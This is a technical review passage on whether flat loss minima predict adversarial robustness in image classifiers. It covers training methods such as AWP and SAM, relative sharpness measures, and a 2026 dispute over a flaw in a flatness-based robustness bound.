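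On MNIST, their limits for the region around each image gave safe l2 distances about 1.4 to 5 times as large as limits for the whole input space, depending on the training method. They also trained networks with a penalty on the differences between the logits' gradients. The penalty applied only at the training images themselves, yet both the guaranteed distances and the distances that attacks needed generally increased. To turn one test image of a 1 into another digit, their attack needed an l2 change of 2.6 on the penalised network, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 on networks with two standard forms of regularisation. The altered image for the penalised network looked like something between a 1 and an 8.

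## Does a flat loss around the trained weights predict robustness?

Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for flat minima (trained weights around which the loss stays low), mainly to improve ordinary accuracy. They usually argue that the loss surface for test images differs slightly from the one for training images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) explain in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* that a small mismatch does little harm if the trained weights lie in a wide basin, but can raise the test loss a lot if the basin is narrow. Linking flatness to robustness against attacks needs a further step, because attacks change the pixels rather than the weights.

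### Trading pixels for weights

A linear layer multiplies the image x by a matrix W. If the attacker adds δ to the image, the output becomes Wx + Wδ. If the weights change by V instead, it becomes Wx + Vx. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) suggests that if the later layers tolerate small shifts in this output caused by changes to the weights, they should also tolerate those caused by changes to the pixels.

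For a single image x, a weight change can exactly reproduce the effect of any pixel change δ. If W is the weight matrix that multiplies the pixels, the weight change is V = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖₂², and its length is at most ‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂ times that of W. For an average digit, an l2 budget of 2 corresponds to weight changes of up to 22% of the length of W, and an l∞ budget of 0.3 to changes of up to 91%.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear networks by approximating them as linear over short distances. It shows that for every small pixel change, some weight change has the same effect on the outputs, but that weight change may have to be much larger. It can be larger by a factor of up to the most that a unit pixel change can move the outputs, divided by the effect of a unit weight change on the output direction that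 the weights influence least. If that effect is close to zero, the loss would have to be flat over a very large region of weights to guarantee robustness to even small pixel changes.

The weight change that has the same effect as an attack also differs from image to image, whereas measures of weight flatness usually apply one change to many images and average the loss. Suppose a classifier chooses digit A if the second of two pixels is brighter than the first, and digit B otherwise, so its weights are (−1, 1). An image of A has pixels (0.5, 0.6) and an image of B has (0.5, 0.4). An attacker can bring either image to the decision boundary by moving each pixel by 0.05. Changing each weight by about 9% can also bring the image of A to the boundary, and about 11% is enough for the image of B, but no single change smaller than 100% brings both there. A weight change that moves one image toward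 the boundary tends to move the other away, so the average loss can look flat even though both images are fragile.

### Three separate claims

Papers on weight flatness and robustness make at least three different claims:

- networks with a flat clean loss have higher robust accuracy;
- among adversarially trained networks, a flat robust loss goes with a small gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images;
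- training that seeks flat weights makes a network more robust.

The gap matters because robust accuracy on test images equals robust accuracy on training images minus the gap. For photographs, the gap can be very large. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 against l∞ attacks at 8/255. After 200 passes through the data, it withstood PGD on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. Robust accuracy on the test images had peaked at pass 103 and then declined while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, which is known as robust overfitting.

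A small gap does not guarantee high robust accuracy. A network that assigns every image the same class has almost no gap, and its loss barely changes when its weights change.

### Rescaling the layers

Any test of these claims needs a measure of flatness. The most obvious one, the curvature of the loss over the weights, is seriously flawed because rescaling the weights can change it without changing any of the network's outputs. In a network of ReLU units, for example, multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next layer by 10 has this effect.

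Suppose a tiny network computes b × ReLU(ax), the input is x = 1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and 1. Both pairs of weights in the table give the same output for every input.

| Weights a and b | Output | Largest curvature | Output after b falls by 0.1 | Output after b falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.9 |

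Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs. Dinh and colleagues used this fact in 2017 to argue that sharp minima can generalise as well as flat ones.

Weights that feed into batch normalisation can also be rescaled without changing the network's output, because the normalisation cancels their scale. Stutz and colleagues found that doubling such weights in a robust network reduced the largest curvature from 1,990 to 505 and halving them raised it to 7,936, while robust accuracy stayed the same.

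One remedy, suggested by the last column of the table, is to measure weight changes relative to the size of the weights in each layer. Plots of the loss surface often apply a similar correction to each filter. Relative flatness, a measure used in a later robustness guarantee, also corrects for rescaling.

### A comparison of robust networks on CIFAR-10

Stutz's group defined two measures of flatness for the robust loss. In both, each layer's weights can change by at most a fraction ξ of their l2 norm.

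- Average-case flatness is the average rise in robust loss over random weight changes. The researchers drew ten random changes with ξ = 0.5.
- Worst-case flatness is the largest rise that any permitted weight change can cause. They searched for it with PGD on the weights and the pixels together, with ξ no larger than 0.003.

A lower number means a flatter surface in both cases. The attack has to start again each time the weights change, because adversarial examples made for the original weights may not fool the altered network.

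The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, with many variants of adversarial training at an l∞ budget of 8/255. They estimated the robust loss with 20 steps of PGD from ten starts and robust accuracy with AutoAttack, both on 1,000 test images. The table shows seven of the networks, with accuracies in percent. The flatness figures are for the weights at the end of training. The last column gives the accuracy when training stopped early, at the peak of robust accuracy on a separate set of images.

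| Training | Robust accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise | Test, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1 | 56.8 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 51.1 |
| AutoAugment (strong random distortions) | 46.0 | 52.1 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 46.5 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 45.7 | 56.9 | 0.35 | 2.68 | 46.4 |
| TRADES | 43.3 | 84.2 | 0.57 | 2.25 | 46.6 |
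| Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks flat regions) | 41.4 | 53.9 | 0.28 | 1.80 | 43.1 |
| SiLU units instead of ReLU | 40.0 | 94.4 | 1.71 | 4.20 | 46.3 |
| Standard adversarial training | 37.2 | 89.3 | 1.21 | 6.48 | 45.4 |

Across all the networks, robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness. Its correlation with the average-case flatness of the clean loss was 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. These results give little support to the claim that a flat clean loss predicts robustness, and the researchers warn against expecting it to.

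The strong correlation of 0.85 is with robust loss, not robust accuracy. After robust overfitting, the average robust loss can reach about 4, well above the 2.3 that uniform guessing would give. Lowering a loss that high mostly makes wrong answers less confident and does little to reduce their number. Among the 19 networks that Stutz's group lists in detail, the correlation between average-case flatness and the share of errors under attack works out to about 0.66.

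Confidence could also account for some of the correlation. If a network misreads many attacked images, enlarging its logits leaves its predictions the same but raises both the robust loss and how much that loss grows when the weights change. Measuring weight changes relative to each layer's weights doesn't correct for this, because the loss itself has changed.

The early-stopping column suggests that the flatness of the final weights largely reflects how far robust overfitting has gone. Standard adversarial training ends 8.5 points behind adversarial weight perturbation, but only one point behind if both stop early. The loss surface also became less flat during training just as robust overfitting set in. Entropy-SGD has the flattest surface in the table by the average-case measure but below-average robust accuracy, because it withstood attacks on only 53.9% of its training images.

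The largest curvature also rose during overfitting within a single training run, but it did not correctly rank different networks by robustness. The Entropy-SGD network had a value of 5,773, while the standard network, which was less robust, had 1,990. Judging flatness by eye was no more reliable. For example, training with smaller batches improved robustness even though the plotted surface looked sharper.

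### Perturbing the weights during training

Correlations cannot establish whether seeking flatness helps, so it is worth looking at training methods that flatten the surface on purpose. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method of Wu and colleagues, attacks both the images and the weights. For each batch, it proceeds as follows:

1. Attack the images with ten steps of PGD.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and move the weights one step in the direction that most increases their average loss. In each layer, the step is at most γ times the length of that layer's weights, with γ around 0.005 or 0.01.
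3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed weights.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with this gradient.

The extra step adds about 8% to training time. The table gives Wu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 as percentages, with a budget of 8/255 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2.

| Network and attack | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, l∞ PGD, best pass | 52.79 | 55.39 |
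| ResNet-18, l∞ PGD, last pass | 44.44 | 54.73 |
| ResNet-18, l2 PGD, best pass | 69.15 | 72.69 |
| ResNet-18, l2 PGD, last pass | 65.93 | 72.08 |
| Wide ResNet, l∞ AutoAttack | 52.60 | 54.04 |
| Wide ResNet with TRADES, l∞ AutoAttack | 53.08 | 56.17 |

AWP raises the l∞ robust accuracy of the network at the end of training by 10 points, but that of the best network from the whole run by less than 3, so most of the benefit comes from preventing robust overfitting. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reaches the same conclusion. It also reports that small weight perturbations somewhat raised the best robust accuracy, while large ones clearly lowered it. The paper attributes this drop to limited capacity, since a network that has to withstand large weight changes has less left for withstanding attacks on its input.

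Wu's group found the same limit. With γ = 0.02, the loss surface was flattest and the gap between training and test robustness was smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Random weight changes hardly helped at any size. They flattened the surface only when they were at least 60% as large as the weights, which also made the network hard to train.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs only the weights. It computes the gradient on clean images, moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes a new gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Google researchers introduced it in 2020 to improve ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it also protects against attacks. Their attacks on CIFAR-10 used an l2 budget of 32/255 (about 0.125), a quarter of the usual one, and an l∞ budget of 1/255, an eighth of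 the usual one.

| Training | Clean | l2 0.125, AutoAttack | l∞ 1/255, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9 | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 37.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4 | 43.6 | 46.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 56.4 |
| Adversarial training, l∞ 8/255 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| Adversarial training, l2 0.5 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 84.1 |

SAM improves robustness to very small adversarial perturbations without lowering clean accuracy, so seeking flat minima seems to have some effect on its own. But switching from Adam to SGD made nearly as much difference as switching from SGD to SAM. On a wider network, SAM with ρ = 0.1 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 2.4 points.

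Zhang and colleagues explain the gain with a model much like Tramèr and Boneh's, in which a classifier can rely on one strong feature or many weak ones. They prove that both SAM and adversarial training shift a linear classifier towards the strong feature. With small perturbations, SAM increases the relative weight of the strong feature by a fraction of about 2ρ²/3, or 0.7% for ρ = 0.1, whereas adversarial training doubles that weight when its budget is half the mean size of the weak features. The model therefore matches the direction of the experimental results, but it makes SAM's large gains on a deep network somewhat surprising.

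### Sharper surfaces after adversarial training

Adversarial training can make a network more robust while making the loss surface around its weights less smooth. Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) found this in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, although they had expected adversarial training to produce flat weights. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, made one adversarial example for each training image, and continued training for 200 passes on the clean and altered images together. With PGD examples, accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 0.0% to 51.2%, but the plotted loss surface was less smooth than before. Training on FGSM examples gave the sharpest surface.

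The method has weaknesses, some of which Prabhu and colleagues point out. Further training from a finished network may lead to different minima than adversarial training from random weights. The adversarial examples also stayed fixed during training, whereas ordinary adversarial training makes new ones at every step. Wu's group adds that the plots used examples made for the original weights, which underestimate the robust loss once the weights move. But that error would make a surface look too flat, so it alone is unlikely to explain the sharp surfaces.

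Later work with new attacks at every step supports the main finding. Liu and colleagues found that the 20 largest curvatures of the robust loss on CIFAR-10 rose with the training budget, even after correcting for the scale of the loss. Among networks trained at the same budget, the flatter ones still tend to have the smaller gap. But sharpness also varies with the budget, so weight flatness cannot be used to compare networks trained at different budgets.

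Comparisons at the same attack budget can also fail. Cao, Yuan and Sayed studied networks trained by several computers at once in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025). In centralised training, the computers update one shared set of weights. In decentralised training, each computer keeps its own weights and regularly averages them with its neighbours'. The differences between neighbours help training escape narrow minima. They prove that for small attack budgets and large batches, decentralised training escapes faster, which favours flatter minima.

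At larger budgets, this advantage can disappear. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the centralised networks were sometimes flatter, yet the decentralised networks were still more accurate under AutoAttack. Cao and colleagues attribute this to optimisation, because centralised training with large batches and strong attacks reduced the training loss less. They conclude that flatness is important but "not the sole determinant" of robustness.

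### Very few tests on digits

Nearly all this evidence comes from photographs, and direct tests on MNIST are rare. The clearest is a small study by Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*. They adversarially trained a linear classifier to tell 0s from 1s, using l2 budgets up to 1 and l∞ budgets up to 0.3. The loss surface over the weights became sharper as the training budget grew, and its largest curvature rose almost in proportion. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images had much less effect.

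The reason is easiest to see in l2. With weights w and a label y of +1 or −1, the worst change of length ε gives the loss

ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₂))

Moving the weights a small distance v at right angles to w increases their length by about v²/(2‖w‖₂). The term ε‖w‖₂ therefore adds curvature equal to ε/‖w‖₂ times the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong digit. With the weights and that probability fixed, doubling the budget ε doubles this extra curvature.

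Yamada and colleagues' proof assumes that the weights minimise the loss on each image separately. That assumption would require every image to have an l2 length equal to the budget, but real digits are about nine times as long as the largest l2 budget they used. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the proof.

The results on digits do not support their further interpretation that sharpness causes poor robustness on new images. At an l∞ budget of 0.3, where the surface was sharpest, accuracy under PGD was slightly higher on test images (96.64%) than on training images (95.40%). The expected pattern did appear on CIFAR-10, where the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 5 points without attacks to 22 points at a budget of 16/255.

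Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) found lower curvature in robustly trained networks in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, which included experiments on MNIST. They measured curvature on clean training images, while Yamada's group used the robust loss, so the results need not conflict. But raw curvature depends on how the weights are scaled, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

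No published study seems to have compared flatness and robustness across many MNIST networks, as Stutz's group did for CIFAR-10. Such a study might find little connection even if flatness matters for photographs, because Schmidt and colleagues found hardly any gap between robust accuracy on training and test digits for flatness to predict.

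## The 2026 dispute over a robustness guarantee from flatness

Experiments with flat weights have produced correlations and some useful training methods, but no proof that a flat network resists attack. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) attempted a proof in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, presented at ICLR 2026. They derived a distance within which the loss of a flat network cannot rise much, and found in experiments that flatness gives no protection beyond it. Opazo (September 2026) showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that the derivation omits a necessary term, so the guaranteed distance can be too large.

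### Relative sharpness of the last layer

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues proposed correcting for the rescaling of layers by multiplying the curvature over one layer's weights by the squared length of those weights (*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). In the earlier two-weight network, b × ReLU(ax), the curvature with respect to b is 1 when (a, b) is (1, 1) and 100 when it is (10, 0.1). Multiplying by b² gives 1 in both cases.

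Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, refined this into "relative flatness", which combines the rows w_s of the layer's weight matrix in pairs:

relative flatness = Σ over s and s′ of (w_s · w_s′) × Tr(H_ss′)

Here H_ss′ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights in rows s and s′, and the trace Tr sums its diagonal entries. Across 110 networks trained on CIFAR-10, relative flatness correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test loss than the four other measures tested.

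Walter and colleagues used the simpler 2019 version, ‖W‖² × Tr(H), where W is the weight matrix of the last layer. This measure is never smaller than relative flatness. They call it relative sharpness because a high value means a sharp surface.

For cross-entropy, this measure has a closed form. The last layer multiplies W by a list of features φ, the outputs of the last hidden layer, to produce the logits. The curvature of the loss with respect to the logit of class j is p_j(1 − p_j), and that logit changes at the rate φᵢ when the weight on feature i changes. The curvature for that weight is therefore p_j(1 − p_j)φᵢ². Adding up all the weights gives

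relative sharpness = ‖W‖² × ‖φ‖² × Σ p_j(1 − p_j)

Suppose ‖W‖² is 10 and ‖φ‖² is 20. For a classifier of ten digits, the measure then depends on the prediction as follows:

| Prediction | Σ p(1 − p) | Relative sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 for one digit, the rest shared equally | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 for one digit, the rest shared equally | 0.020 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 for each of two digits | 0.5 | 100 |
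| 0.1 for every digit | 0.9 | 180 |

The true label does not appear in the formula. A network that gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.99 has the same relative sharpness as one that gives the right digit 0.99, if their weights and features have the same lengths.

Walter and colleagues argue that looking at the last layer is enough. In a ReLU network, all the curvature comes from the loss and passes backwards through the layers, so if it vanishes at the last layer, it also vanishes in the earlier ones.

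### From pixels to features to weights

The derivation converts a change to the image into a change to the last layer's weights, in four steps:

1. Suppose the earlier layers never increase l2 distances by more than a factor L, and the features always have length at least r. Changing the image by an l2 distance δ then moves the features by at most Lδ. As a fraction of their own length, they move by at most Δ = Lδ/r.
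2. The changed features equal φ + ΔAφ, where the matrix A turns φ into the direction of the change. Since W(φ + ΔAφ) = (W + ΔWA)φ, adding ΔWA to the weights has exactly the same effect on the logits.
3. A Taylor expansion in the weights bounds the rise in loss by Δ‖W‖‖G‖ + Δ²κ/2 plus a remainder of order Δ³. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights, and κ is the relative sharpness.
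4. At a minimum of the loss, G is zero and the first term disappears.

With k classes and m features, the result is

rise in loss ≤ L²δ²κ / (2r²) + kmL⁶δ³ / (24r³)

If an attack can move the features by at most 2% of their length, the term with κ is 0.0008 for the confident prediction with a sharpness of 4.0, and 0.02 for the undecided one with a sharpness of 100.

Walter and colleagues then apply the bound to every image in a dataset, assuming the weights minimise the average loss on that dataset. Solving for δ gives a radius within which no image's loss can rise by more than a chosen tolerance. The radius grows as the sharpness falls, but only up to a limit set by the cubic term. They caution that the bound is not meant to be tight in practice.

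### Wider basins with the same boundary

To test the theory, Walter and colleagues trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They then multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor s between 0.25 and 50, without retraining. This scales the logits without changing any predicted label, but a large s makes the loss surface very flat around a clear prediction.

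They attacked the images with 25 small PGD steps, up to an l2 distance of 0.025, and evaluated the rescaled networks along the same paths. The original ResNet-18 still classified 90.33% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly after this weak attack. The loss rose less as s increased, and for most images the rise approached zero. At s = 50, the loss in one example stayed almost constant along most of the path and then rose sharply. Walter and colleagues call the level part a basin. Images with lower sharpness at the start of the path tended to have wider basins, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

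The basins cannot extend past the decision boundary, which rescaling does not move. In the earlier linear example with a margin of 0.2, multiplying the logits by 50 gives a loss of 0.03 at a distance of 0.19 and 3.5 at a distance of 0.21. Consistent with this, Walter and colleagues found that flattening did not prevent label flips.

Under a stronger attack, ten steps of l∞ PGD at 8/255, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 0% at s = 1 to 93% at s = 100, which is its accuracy on clean images. Relative sharpness correlated strongly with accuracy under this attack. But flattening the loss surface had only masked the gradient. The adversarial examples found at s = 1 fooled all the rescaled networks every time, so true robust accuracy was still 0%.

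An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had much wider basins in absolute terms. Walter and colleagues followed its attack paths to an l2 distance of 0.5, twenty times as far as for the ordinary network. Yet the traces of the two networks' Hessians were similar, about 1.0 for the adversarially trained network and 0.6 for the ordinary one. They attribute this similarity to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence. Curvature at the image thus did not reflect a large difference in robustness between two networks of the same architecture.

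### Flat regions where the network is wrong

*The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, had reported a further problem. It measured relative sharpness at every step of a PGD attack on CIFAR images. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about three steps and then fell to almost zero, while the loss kept rising. The final adversarial examples lay in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong.

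The closed form explains the pattern. The table shows the course of an attack on a two-class classifier, leaving out any change in the length of the features.

| Probability of the true class | Loss | Σ p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 |

Sharpness peaks at the decision boundary, where the network gives two classes similar probabilities, and falls again as the network becomes confident in the wrong class. Flatness therefore reflects confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

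Adversarial training moved the flat regions further away. When the group attacked networks trained at budgets above 5/255, the images stayed in sharp regions after 20 steps at 12/255 but reached flat ones again after 50 steps at 24/255.

The difference in sharpness might help detect attacks. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a single sharpness threshold separated clean from attacked images with 92% accuracy, but an attacker who knows the threshold could probably evade it. If sharpness rises from its starting value to a peak at the boundary and then falls to almost zero, it passes the starting value again after the label has changed. Stopping the attack there would leave a misclassified image with ordinary sharpness.

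Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness implies "local but not global adversarial robustness". A flat loss surface at an image limits how fast the loss can rise nearby, but doesn't constrain the loss outside the flat region. They call for new measures that separate the stability of the features from the confidence of the last layer.

### A term that cancels only on average

Opazo objects to the fourth step of the derivation. If the weights minimise the average loss over a dataset, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients for individual examples may not be, because they can cancel in the average. A guarantee for every image in the dataset therefore has to keep each image's gradient term.

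His counterexample has two classes, one feature equal to the input x, and three training examples, all with x = 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The classifier has one weight per class, 0 for class 0 and ln 2 (about 0.69) for class 1. At x = 1 it gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, which equals the share of examples in class 1, so no other probability gives a lower average loss.

The gradient with respect to the class 1 weight is −1/3 for each example of class 1 and +2/3 for the example of class 0. These add up to zero, although none of them is zero. An attacker now changes the input of one class 1 example from 1 to 0.99:

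| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss at x = 1 | 0.40547 |
| Loss at x = 0.99 | 0.40778 |
| Actual rise | 0.00232 |
| Rise allowed by the published bound | 0.000011 |
| Bound with the gradient term restored | 0.0033 |

The actual rise is more than 210 times the published bound. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the published formula certifies a radius of 0.0299, but a change of 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance. Walter and colleagues warn that their bound is loose, but that does not explain this result, because a loose bound should overestimate the rise and this one underestimates it.

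The mismatch grows as the change δ shrinks, because the actual rise in loss is roughly proportional to δ while the published bound shrinks at least as fast as δ². At δ = 0.001, the actual rise is about 2,200 times the bound. Opazo proves that no bound with only squared and cubic terms can hold near an example where the loss has a nonzero gradient.

The flaw does not depend on the example's use of two different labels for the same input. With cross-entropy, the gradient for an example is zero only if the true class has a probability of exactly 1 or the features are all zero, and finite weights never produce a probability of 1. High confidence doesn't help much. For two classes, the slope is proportional to 1 − p and the curvature to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. Both shrink at the same rate as p approaches 1, so the missing slope term still dominates for small enough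 changes.

The original theorem of Petzka and colleagues avoids the problem because it covers only the average rise in loss over all the examples and random directions of change. In Opazo's example, lowering all three inputs to 0.99 raises the loss on the two examples of class 1 and lowers it on the third. The average rise is 0.000005, within the bound of 0.000011.

Petzka and colleagues warned in 2019 that large changes in loss, such as those caused by adversarial examples, "can be hidden in the mean". Their measure bounds the effect of applying one matrix to the features of every example, whereas an attacker chooses a different change for each image. They illustrated the difference with two examples that have nearly the same features, such as (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), but are pushed at right angles to each other. A single matrix that produces both changes must stretch some vectors by a factor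 of at least 141. The bound grows with the square of that factor, so it becomes about 20,000 times as large and practically useless.

### One classifier with many scores

Opazo also objects to the measure itself. Adding the same vector v to every row of W shifts every logit by the same amount, v·φ. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but changes ‖W‖² and therefore relative sharpness.

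In the example with three training points, the weights 0 and 0.69 give a relative sharpness of 0.21. Adding 10 to both weights leaves the probability for every input unchanged but raises the relative sharpness to 95. Subtracting their average from the original weights gives −0.35 and 0.35, with a relative sharpness of 0.11. Full relative flatness is 0.11 for all three versions because it includes products between rows, which cancel the effect of the shift.

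Because of this dependence, the certified radius is partly a result of how the weights are stored. As Opazo points out, this does not by itself make a certificate false, since a valid bound may be tighter for one version of a network than for another. Subtracting the average row from every row removes the ambiguity and gives the lowest value that any shift can produce. Setting one class's row to zero, another common convention, doubles the measure on average. In five CIFAR-10 networks stored in the usual way, the uncorrected measure began only 10% to 12% above the corrected one, and further training with weight decay, which shrinks the weights, brought the two closer together. The missing gradient term is therefore the more serious flaw for evaluating ordinary trained networks.

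The ambiguity matters more when the measure is part of the training objective. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), Han, Adilova and colleagues used the same formula to push networks away from flat weights, and found that the networks took longer to succeed on new data. Opazo took pairs of networks with the same predicted probabilities but sharpness values that differed by a factor of 100, and trained each network for one step with this objective. In all five pairs of fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the two networks then differed by at least 0.99 in some predicted probability. When he subtracted the average row first, the pairs stayed practically identical. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, adds that relative flatness also changes with the network's confidence.

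### The repaired bound

Opazo's replacement works directly with the features. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D the largest l2 distance between any two rows of W. For every change d to the features,

rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖‖g‖ + D²‖d‖²/8

The dataset guarantee left out the first term. The second term comes from a bound on the curvature of the loss over the features. In any direction, this curvature equals the variance of the rows' components in that direction, with each row weighted by its predicted probability. Those components differ by at most D, so their variance is at most D²/4, which the Taylor expansion halves to D²/8. Adding the same vector to every row changes neither g nor D.

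In the three-point example, g has length 0.231 and D is 0.693, so the bound for a change of 0.01 is 0.002317. The actual rise is 0.002316.

Opazo tested both versions on five trained CIFAR-10 ResNets and 2,048 test images, giving 10,240 network-image pairs. For each pair, he moved the features by a fixed fraction of their length in the direction that increased the loss fastest.

| Change, as a fraction of feature length | Pairs where the rise exceeds the sharpness term | Median ratio of gradient term to sharpness term | Median ratio of repaired bound to actual rise |
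|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

The repaired bound held in every measurement, but at a change of 1% it was typically 38 times the actual rise. With a tolerance of 0.1, a radius calculated from sharpness alone was too large for 24.4% of the pairs.

This comparison leaves out the cubic term of the published bound, which depends on L and could be large for a deep network. For the larger changes, the full bound might therefore fail less often than these figures suggest. It must still fail for small enough changes, because the cubic term shrinks faster than the other terms.

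The repaired bound is also not yet a guarantee for images, because converting a safe distance in the features into one in the pixels requires dividing it by L, and a useful value of L is hard to obtain for a deep network. The bound also no longer contains the flatness of the loss over the weights. It combines a gradient with a limit on curvature, like the bound from slope and curvature around an image, so it is more informative about stable features than about flat minima.

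### What remains of the original findings

Opazo accepts the closed form as a valid upper bound on relative flatness, and Walter and colleagues' experiments do not rely on the faulty step. The last layer's weights stay fixed during a PGD attack, so adding a vector to every row would multiply all the sharpness values along the path by the same number, without removing the peak near the boundary or the later fall. The negative half of Walter and colleagues' conclusion, that a flat surface at an image does not protect it against larger changes, therefore still holds.

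The positive half no longer has a valid proof. A small relative sharpness does not guarantee the published radius, and any correct guarantee also has to account for the slope of the loss at each image. Flatness and local stability may still occur together in practice, because a very confident prediction has both a small slope and a small curvature. The rescaling experiments are consistent with this, but they measured how much the loss rose along particular attack paths, so they cannot replace a proof.

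Walter and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply as of early December 2026. The counterexample is simple enough to check by hand, so a reply could narrow the guarantee or add assumptions but could not restore the guarantee as stated.

Neither 2026 paper includes MNIST experiments. Walter and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Opazo used CIFAR-10 and small arithmetic tasks. In 2019 Petzka and colleagues computed the simpler measure for fully connected MNIST networks but did not attack them. In each of the four hidden layers, the measure had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the gap between training and test error. The algebra on both sides of the dispute applies to any softmax classifier, including one for digits, but the published bound assumes images with an l2 length of at most 1. The average MNIST digit has a length of 9.21, so applying the bound to MNIST would require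 scaling down the images and the attack budgets together.
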